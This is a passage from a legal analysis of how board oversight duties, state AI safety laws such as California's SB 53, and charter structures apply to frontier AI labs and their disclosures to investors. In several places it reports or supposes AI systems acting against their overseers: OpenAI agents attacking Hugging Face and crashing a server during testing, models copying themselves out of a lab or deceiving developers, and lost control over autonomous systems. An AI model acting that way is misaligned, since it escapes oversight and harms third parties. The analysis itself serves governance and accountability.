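| Publish a report on a new model, summarising its risk assessments and any outside testing | By the time of release | Seldom, unless the report would have exposed the danger |
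| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Seldom, unless officials would have intervened |

SB 53 does not forbid a lab to release a dangerous model. A lab that publishes an adequate framework, follows it and describes the risks honestly may have complied with every provision, even if its model then causes a catastrophe. The directors' decision to accept the danger would then look like a business decision, and the shareholder would again have to argue against SolarWinds.

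### Employees' reports that must reach the directors

SB 53's whistleblower section does the most to keep a board informed. A large lab must let employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee must believe in good faith that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated the Act's rules on safety and disclosure. The lab must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

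Suppose an evaluator believes that a manager removed a failed biological weapons test from a release memo. Under Delaware's rules, the warning might stop with the chief executive. Under California's rule, if the evaluator uses the anonymous channel, the complaint and the company's response must go to the directors by the next quarterly deadline. Executives have no right to withhold the complaint. McCormick objected to executives having that discretion at Teligent.

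A safety specialist's claim to the directors that the lab is breaking a named law could legally count as a red flag, like the former lawyer's letter at Regions Bank. If the directors never receive such a report because the lab has no anonymous channel, a shareholder could cite the missing channel as evidence that the board had no proper reporting system.

The channel has gaps. It covers safety staff but not, for example, a sales engineer who notices customers misusing a model. Lawmakers removed contractors, who may do some of a lab's testing, from the whistleblower protections. Because reports are quarterly, one may reach the board after the release it concerns. The Act does not say who must run the channel, so management may run it. An executive might then try to send the board a summary instead of the complaints, but the Act requires the lab to share "the disclosures", which suggests that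 a summary would not be enough.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The clause that allows penalties of $1 million does not list the duty to send reports to directors. Employees can sue over breaches of the whistleblower section, but someone who complained anonymously may never learn whether the directors saw the complaint.

At OpenAI, the rule may not cover the people with the most responsibility for safety. The Act refers to directors of the "large frontier developer", while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. OpenAI would have to arrange for the committee to receive the reports unless the committee's members also sit on the company's board or the foundation counts as a developer.

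### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, and must report safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and can write detailed rules under it. Those rules could eventually resemble the close regulation that Blue Bell and Boeing faced. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

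Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits, but PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* cites an Associated Press report that New York requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough.

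The Illinois auditors will test whether a lab has followed its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A lab could therefore pass with standards that are too low. But a finding that the lab had broken its framework would still be valuable to a board, because it would identify a breach of law and come from outside management. Directors should make sure they receive the full audit report.

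California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing the controls that companies need to comply with state law. As Xinhua describes them, neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor.

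The European Union's AI Act is a binding regulation with heavier penalties than California's SB 53. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A developer that does not adequately reduce a systemic risk may have broken the law even if it described the risk honestly. A shareholder who could prove that the directors knew of such a breach would have a firmer basis for a claim than under most of SB 53.

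Labs can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases, and for someone to assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that the lab's risk processes are adequate. A lab that departs from the code may still comply with the Act in other ways. The Act and the code also cover more kinds of incidents than California's law does. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading the reporting duty broadly and cites guidelines that count a model copying itself out of the lab as a serious cybersecurity breach. California would require a report of such copying only if someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

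### Whether Congress will override the states

The state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order does not itself repeal state statutes.

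Congress could override state AI laws. A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026). A Senate bill described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Both bills were still drafts when these reports appeared.

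The two drafts could have opposite effects on directors. If Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, a lab's board would move closer to the position of SolarWinds' directors, although European law would still apply to the lab's business in Europe. Under a federal duty of care, releasing a model without reasonable precautions could be illegal in itself, even if the lab had broken no promise.

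### The argument that both laws bind the same board

Stanford Law School's March 2026 post on self-improving AI argues that SB 53 has already made safety a legal compliance matter at the leading labs. Most of them are Delaware corporations with large operations in California, so the post says California's safety rules and Delaware's oversight duty "govern the same board". It concludes that directors should ask management for evidence that the lab is complying with SB 53. It also advises a lab's general counsel to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance obligation, because the more the record shows directors treating it as an efficiency project, the more their case resembles SolarWinds.

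The basic argument is sound because SolarWinds' shareholders could cite only guidance and a stock exchange's guide, whereas a lab's shareholders can cite a statute with penalties. If the directors know the lab is violating the statute and let the violation continue, they face the same problem as the directors of Regions Bank.

Failing to file a report in California does not automatically prove bad faith in Delaware, and the post recommends that shareholders treat such a failure as one fact among several. It also distinguishes a board that heard about its obligations and ignored them from a board whose lawyers never mentioned them. Both have governed badly, but according to the post, only the first has acted in bad faith.

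Its advice about presentation deserves more scepticism. Labelling a risk "compliance" or "business risk" on a slide can prove what the directors knew, but it does not create or remove a legal duty. If a general counsel tells the board that dropping a test would violate SB 53, the directors will find it much harder to claim later that they were unaware of the law. Such a clear warning helps a board that wants to comply, but executives who want to protect directors might prefer vaguer language. The oversight duty only partly discourages vagueness, because directors who ask sensible questions and get bland answers have not acted in bad faith.

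### When a lab writes its own rules

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes, and the penalty clause expressly covers failure to do so. Commitments that would otherwise be company policy are therefore legal obligations for as long as they remain in the framework, even though the developer chose them freely.

In a hypothetical case, two labs release similar models. The first has promised in its framework that outside specialists will test every new model for biological weapons risk before release. The tests would delay a launch, so its directors knowingly approve the release without them. The second has promised only to conduct "appropriate" testing, with outside help where management finds it useful, and its directors approve a release after a brief internal test. Criminals then use each model to make a weapon that outside testers would have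 warned about.

The first lab's directors face a serious risk of liability because they knowingly had the company break a law, and keeping the promise could have prevented the harm. The second lab's directors accepted at least as much danger, but a shareholder would struggle to show that the lab broke its framework, and would have only a claim about business risk. The law therefore gives labs a reason to make vague promises, even though the first lab's framework was better for the public.

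A weak promise does not protect the second board completely. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the lab deals with all ten subjects, so a nearly empty one might not comply. The ban on misleading statements would apply if the lab advertised its testing as rigorous. European law also imposes duties that the lab did not write. The board would still need to make a good-faith effort to hear about mission-critical risks, although Glasscock's reasoning suggests that courts are less likely to find bad faith when no law is involved.

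The first lab could also have weakened its framework before the launch. SB 53 permits this if the lab publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it sets no minimum standard for the justification. The change would at least be public, and where a board must approve it, as at Anthropic, the directors would have to decide openly to lower the standard. Their papers would also show whether they dropped the old test because it had proved useless or because it was holding up the launch.

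### The suits of November 2026

Three lawsuits filed in November 2026 raise related issues, but none includes a claim that a board failed to oversee AI safety. All three are at an early stage.

On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking an injunction to block their development of AI models, CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The suit does not name the companies' directors as defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems but keep building more capable ones. It cites the July break-in, which it says OpenAI took days to discover, and reports that companies were investigating thousands of other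 autonomous attacks and similar losses of control.

Four days later California sued OpenAI, also over what the company owes the public. The state alleges that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

Either suit could still affect directors later. A ruling that releasing or running poorly controlled models is unlawful would give shareholders the breach of positive law that SolarWinds' shareholders lacked. The complaints also put specific allegations in front of the boards, much as a whistleblower's suit did at AmerisourceBergen. Directors who read an allegation about their own company's safeguards would be wise to ask management for evidence in reply, even though an unproven allegation does not show that the company has broken the law.

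In the third suit, a shareholder has brought a derivative claim in a California federal court against the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the suit alleges that the board ignored warnings that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints, which led to a "tidal wave of litigation". Because the suit alleges breaches of copyright and biometric privacy law, it avoids the difficulty that defeated SolarWinds' shareholders. It may show how a court treats warnings about AI that reach a board, but it concerns how Google obtained its training data, not whether its models are dangerous.

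## How charters and the state of incorporation change the answer

The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, regardless of where the company has its offices or where a shareholder sues. For example, the suit against Alphabet's directors is in a California court, but Delaware law determines their duties to the company. A company can also change some of the rules through its charter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

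### Where the labs are incorporated

| Company | State | Type | Who can sue its directors on its behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI Foundation | Delaware | Nonprofit | Its own directors and the attorney general |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | Shareholders |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders |
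| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders |
| Microsoft | Washington | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Texas | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, if they hold enough shares |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share offering, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation. Alphabet and Meta also listed Delaware in their annual reports for 2024, and Microsoft listed Washington. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024 and bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two years later.

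AI is only part of the business at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, so a shareholder would find it harder to show that AI safety is mission-critical there than at OpenAI or Anthropic. A safety report from Google's AI laboratory also has to pass through more layers of management before it reaches Alphabet's directors.

### What a public purpose requires directors to learn

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires directors of these corporations to balance their company's stated purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

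Under Section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors who strike this balance satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, likens this to the business judgment rule. A lab's directors could therefore approve a profitable release that carried some danger to the public, or give up the profit to avoid the danger, without a court second-guessing them.

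The word "informed" arguably widens what directors must find out. Directors of an ordinary company need to know about harm to outsiders mainly because it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Directors of a public benefit corporation need to know how a model might hurt people in order to balance those people's interests sensibly, even if the harm would never cost the company anything. But there has been very little litigation over such purposes, according to the chapter, so this reading is largely untested.

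Few people could enforce the balancing rule. Directors owe no duty to the public under it, so someone harmed by a model could not sue them for striking the balance badly. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. A 2% stake in OpenAI would cost roughly $15 billion, judging by recent estimates of the foundation's holding, so a listing would make such a suit far easier to bring.

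Damages are also unlikely. Unless the charter says otherwise, failing to balance the interests properly does not count as bad faith for exculpation purposes if the director has no conflict of interest. A court could still order the board to reconsider.

These limits apply to suits over how directors balanced safety against profit. A shareholder with a few shares can still bring an ordinary oversight claim, such as one alleging that the directors had no system for hearing about dangerous test results. The directors might reply that the claim is really about that balance, and that the shareholder therefore needs a 2% stake. Basing the claim on a breach of a statute, such as California's SB 53, could make that reply less persuasive.

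### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI's charter goes further. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

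Suppose OpenAI's security staff ask for a month to fix a weakness, and the directors refuse because a competitor is about to launch. This could be a lawful business decision at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's directors would break its charter if they refused in order to protect revenue. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), the Court of Chancery treated it as bad faith to deliberately violate a shareholder-approved stock option plan and make false disclosures about it. A knowing breach of a charter could support a similar argument, even if the directors broke no safety statute.

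Proving why the directors refused would be difficult. A director might sincerely believe that a quick release serves humanity by speeding up medical research or by keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead, but one who cared mainly about revenue could give the same reasons in the minutes.

The charter rule concerns what directors may weigh. It does not expressly require them to investigate anything, but it does affect which information is material. If only the mission counts, a board paper that covers a model's expected sales in detail and its dangers in a paragraph is a poor basis for a safety decision. It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, points out that the company has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue.

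### A committee that can stop a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more power than most board committees. It became an independent oversight body in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The restructuring kept it in the nonprofit, whose directors owe their duties to the mission and the public rather than to investors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the foundation and the company must also give the committee effective approval rights over the company's safety and security actions.

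The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

Its access to information is weaker than its power to act. Under the memorandum, the chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair is also entitled to everything that board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about safety and security. That should include the employee complaints that SB 53 requires a lab to send its directors. But if management never tells the company's board about a failed test, the chair won't learn of it through this right either. Teligent's directors had the same problem, because executives chose what to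 report.

The committee's remit covers model development, and it can require safeguards there, but only if it hears about a danger in time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these earlier problems.

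### Who works for the committee

The memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the employees, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the foundation's board decides. So the committee could probably demand that the company's evaluators rerun a test.

Those evaluators would still be company employees, and their careers would depend on the executives whose claims they were checking. The memorandum doesn't prevent the foundation from hiring its own testers, and the foundation could afford them, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation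 was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A director with his background can spot a weak evaluation that a banker would miss, though a part-time director cannot rerun many evaluations himself.

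Christiano also has strong views on the subject he oversees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought outsiders should judge labs by behaviour and results they can verify. His statement is too general to count as a red flag under the Boeing ruling. But if the committee later accepted a thin report on the risk of losing control, he would find it hard to argue that he hadn't understood the danger.

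Critics doubt that the foundation, the committee's parent, is independent enough of the company. The two boards had almost the same members, and the agreements required only that, within a year, the foundation have a second director who was not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique written a year after the agreements, nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

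Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence (KPBS, 2025). Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is the best answer to Weissman's criticism so far, although little is public about why the committee asked for the delays.

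### What the attorneys general can enforce

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so the power to sue its directors belongs mainly to the attorney general and to fellow directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A member of the public who thought the safety committee had neglected its work would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

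California can take disputes over its memorandum with OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. The foundation must notify the state of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a charter amendment that weakens the foundation's rights. Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's board twice a year.

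These terms do more to protect OpenAI's governance structure than to verify the information its directors receive. OpenAI must give the state timely information about its operations before the meetings, but the memorandum does not expressly entitle the state to safety reports or test results. The attorney general may hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions and changes that require 21 days' notice. If the committee kept all its powers but accepted whatever management told it, the state would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement. It could still argue that the committee's members had neglected their duties as nonprofit directors. The state can also act against unsafe conduct without relying on the agreement. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the attorney general's office announced an investigation of the July attack, and the *Los Angeles Times*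 reports that in November California sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, outsiders influence safety by choosing directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company set up the trust with five trustees who were to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust also advises the board and management on risk.

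According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors before the planned share offering. Ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario Amodei (the chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (the president), and investors elected one. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. Because the chief executive breaks ties, the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trust filled the seat.

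Anthropic's offering would give its founders more power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as letting the founders largely run the company through their own special share, Class F. They and employees could together overrule the trust. The trust's influence would grow once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

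Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* entitles the trust to the same risk papers as the board, so the trust has better access to safety information than its voting power suggests. OpenAI's committee has no such written right to particular documents. But the policy does not let the trust veto a release, and the board can amend the policy. The trust's own agreement is not public, so it may contain further rights or limits.

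Nobody has much reason to sue trustees for being too lenient about safety. Anthropic's lawyers have written that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift* observes that those shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who let it pursue an unsafe and profitable strategy. The trust also could not easily sue the directors over how they weigh the public benefit, because such a suit requires owning at least 2% of the company's shares and the trust holds a single Class T share. Its practical remedy is to replace the directors it elects.

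The directors the trust chooses still owe their duties to the company under Delaware law, and they may rely on management's reports as section 141(e) allows. The trust can choose people who are likely to ask hard questions, but they have the same legal duty to ask as the directors the founders choose.

### Reliance in Texas and Washington

The wording of Texas's reliance rule is stricter than Delaware's. Section 3.102 of the Texas Business Organizations Code lets directors rely on officers, employees and suitable experts if they do so in good faith and "with ordinary care". Directors cannot rely in good faith if they know something that makes reliance unwarranted. A SpaceX director who relied on an obviously incomplete test report about an xAI model might fail the ordinary care requirement.

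The director would probably still not have to pay. In 2025 Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its code for listed companies and others that opt in. The law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests, and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents. A shareholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove that the director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act outside the company's powers. Carelessness alone is therefore not enough to make the director liable, even if the charter has no exculpation clause.

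Delaware law usually leads to the same result as Texas law for careless directors who have an exculpation clause. The two states could differ over a board that consciously ignored a danger that involved no breach of the law. Delaware recognises this kind of bad faith in principle, although its courts rarely find it. In Texas, a shareholder would have to persuade a court that the board's inaction was intentional misconduct.

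A shareholder might not be able to bring the case at all, because Texas's 2025 law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for derivative suits. An unlisted company can do the same if it has opted in to the statutory business judgment rule and has at least 500 shareholders. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, adopted the 3% requirement in May 2025, when a stake that size was worth about $30 billion. Delaware has no minimum for ordinary derivative suits. Texas also excludes most emails and text messages from the records that shareholders may inspect. Such records helped show what Boeing's directors had heard and when.

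A strict threshold would leave few shareholders, mostly large funds and insiders, able to challenge a lab's board. The board's own independent checks would then matter more, but the directors would have less legal reason to arrange them.

Under Washington law, which governs Microsoft's board, directors may rely on employees only if they reasonably believe them to be "reliable and competent" in the matters they present. Delaware's Section 141(e) appears to set no such condition for in-house staff. So if Microsoft's marketing manager ran its biosecurity tests, the wording of Washington's statute would itself give a shareholder grounds to challenge the board's reliance on the results.

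### Whether these structures secure safety

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Directors who believe this of a chief executive can no longer rely in good faith on what he tells them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

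*Amoral Drift* uses this episode to argue that labs have guarded against the wrong people. Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way market pressure leads companies to give up their social commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent it by weakening shareholders. The chapter argues that the greater pressure comes from "superstakeholders", such as employees paid in shares and technology companies that supply money and computing power. They stand to gain from growth, and the lab cannot easily replace them.

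The argument applies to safety reports as well as board votes, because the staff who write the reports may also hold shares. Insulating the board does not solve that problem if all its information comes from people who are not insulated.

Some later evidence counts against the chapter's pessimism. When the chapter appeared, OpenAI was planning to leave the nonprofit with only a "significant" stake in the company. The 2025 agreements instead kept the nonprofit in control and added the mission-only rule. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The safety committee has since delayed models without causing a revolt. But delaying a model challenges management much less than dismissing a chief executive does, so it remains unclear how the committee would fare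 in a serious confrontation.

Fan and Nguyen, who studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. The change would matter most at a lab without such a committee. Its directors could no longer treat safety as a matter for management alone, and a shareholder could cite the missing committee as a breach of law. xAI's history supports making the committee mandatory, because the company began as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the following year.

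Having a committee does not guarantee that directors will be informed, as SolarWinds' two cybersecurity committees showed. OpenAI already had a strong safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A useful law would have to specify which reports go to the committee without management's approval and give the committee a budget to hire its own testers.

Corporate law is also an awkward place for such a rule. A Delaware requirement would not bind SpaceX or Microsoft, and a lab that disliked it could reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did. A rule limited to startups would also leave out Alphabet and Meta. States could avoid both problems by putting the requirement in a safety statute like SB 53, which applies to large developers wherever they are incorporated.

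## What directors must check before selling shares to the public

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, finances and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement misstated a material fact or was misleading because it left one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers can sue the company, the banks that underwrote the sale and every director, including directors who did not sign the statement.

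Under section 11, once buyers have shown the falsehood, the director must prove that he or she took proper care, whereas under Delaware's oversight duty the shareholder must prove the director's bad faith. Exculpation and section 141(e) do not help against a section 11 claim, because they are state rules and section 11 is federal law. For the same reason, Texas's protections for directors would not help SpaceX's board against such a claim.

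### Two standards of care

If a registration statement contains a false statement, what a director has to prove depends on who vouched for it. An accountant, engineer or other professional can certify part of the registration statement and consent in writing to being named as the expert for that part. In most filings, only the audited accounts are certified by an expert.

For the parts without a named expert, directors have to prove that:

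1. they investigated reasonably;
2. they then believed that the statements were true and omitted nothing material; and
3. they had reasonable grounds for that belief.

Directors do not have to investigate the parts that a named expert certified. They have to prove only that they did not believe those parts were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

Both tests apply to what directors believed on the day the registration took effect, which is often weeks after the first filing. The standard for reasonableness is what a prudent person would do when managing their own property. Under an SEC rule, courts should consider each director's role and whether the director reasonably relied on officers whose jobs gave them knowledge of the facts. An outside director can therefore check less than an executive. Directors who cannot get a false statement corrected can protect themselves by resigning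 before the effective date and disclaiming responsibility for the statement in writing to the company and the SEC.

### Directors who took management's word

*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows that a passive outside director can expect little sympathy from a court. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and was bankrupt by the end of 1962. Its registration statement overstated sales and orders and concealed how many customers were behind on their payments.

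One outside director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board a month before the sale. He had checked the company's credit reports and heard good things from its banks. At a board meeting the day before the registration statement took effect, he glanced at an earlier draft of it and signed a separate signature page. He believed two executives who told the directors that everything was correct.

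The federal court in New York held Auslander liable for the parts that no expert had certified. It reasoned that a prudent person would not make an important decision without knowing any of the relevant facts, relying only on "comparative strangers", and that being new to the board did not excuse him. But he had a good defence for the audited figures, because he trusted the auditors and had no reason to doubt them.

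The court expected more of another director, Grant, who was also the company's lawyer and had drafted the registration statement. He honestly believed it was accurate, but he had not read contracts and minutes that would have exposed the errors. The court said he could reasonably be required to check "matters easily verifiable", though not to conduct an audit.

### When an expert's word is not enough

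WorldCom, a telecoms company, sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 while its executives were disguising ordinary costs as investments. Investors sued the underwriting banks, which have the same defence as directors. The banks replied that an accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had certified the annual accounts.

In a December 2004 ruling, the federal court in New York refused to rule for the banks without a trial. WorldCom had reported spending about 42% of its revenue to use other companies' lines, while AT&T spent about 47% and Sprint about 53%. The court held that a jury could find this unexplained advantage was a red flag that should have led the banks to question the audit. It also held that an accountant's letter about unaudited quarterly figures did not make those figures an expert's work.

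In 2005, twelve former WorldCom directors together paid about $25 million of their own money to settle investors' claims. Outside directors almost never have to pay settlements personally.

A red flag under section 11 can be much weaker than one under Delaware law, because it only has to give a prudent person reason to doubt the statement. Some of the reports that Zurn called too general in her 2026 Boeing ruling might have been specific enough to defeat a section 11 defence.

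### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its Form S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the company priced its shares at $83 that day. By the offering's close on 20 November, it had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at that price. The SEC's declaration allowed the sale but did not endorse the registration statement's contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy.

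The statements that changed most concerned a risk threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The threshold is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. Anthropic meets it if the company either observes or expects such a doubling. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

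*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. In the last version, Anthropic deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic had also warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In November it added that it had already failed to notice one in time.

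Directors who approved the October text and never looked at it again would therefore have been answerable on 18 November for statements they had not read. They also had reasons to ask questions. The day before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. But a careful director would have asked whether investors would understand the difference. METR had also said publicly on 5 November that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

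Anthropic's statements about safeguards were more general. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that it has "strict guardrails and trusted access programs" to deal with misuse such as designing biological weapons. Courts often dismiss words like "strict" as sales talk that no investor would rely on. But whether the access programs exist and cover the dangerous models is a question of fact, which directors could have checked by asking for test results and a list of who had access.

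In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators in the company whatever other labs do, but makes further measures to pace AI development depend on the whole industry. If that reading is right, directors needed to know whether the evaluators had started work and what they could see.

On the cover, Anthropic writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors will form a majority of the "authorized" board, a description that remains true even when one of their seats is empty. It also discloses that it is a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

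Anthropic also warned that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" that people would then struggle to understand or control. A board that approved that disclosure would find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to doubt management's view of those processes.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could not lawfully have sold those shares before its registration took effect, so section 11 covers whatever it told buyers about the safety of its xAI models. Investors would have to show that a misstatement about xAI was material to SpaceX as a whole, including its rocket business.

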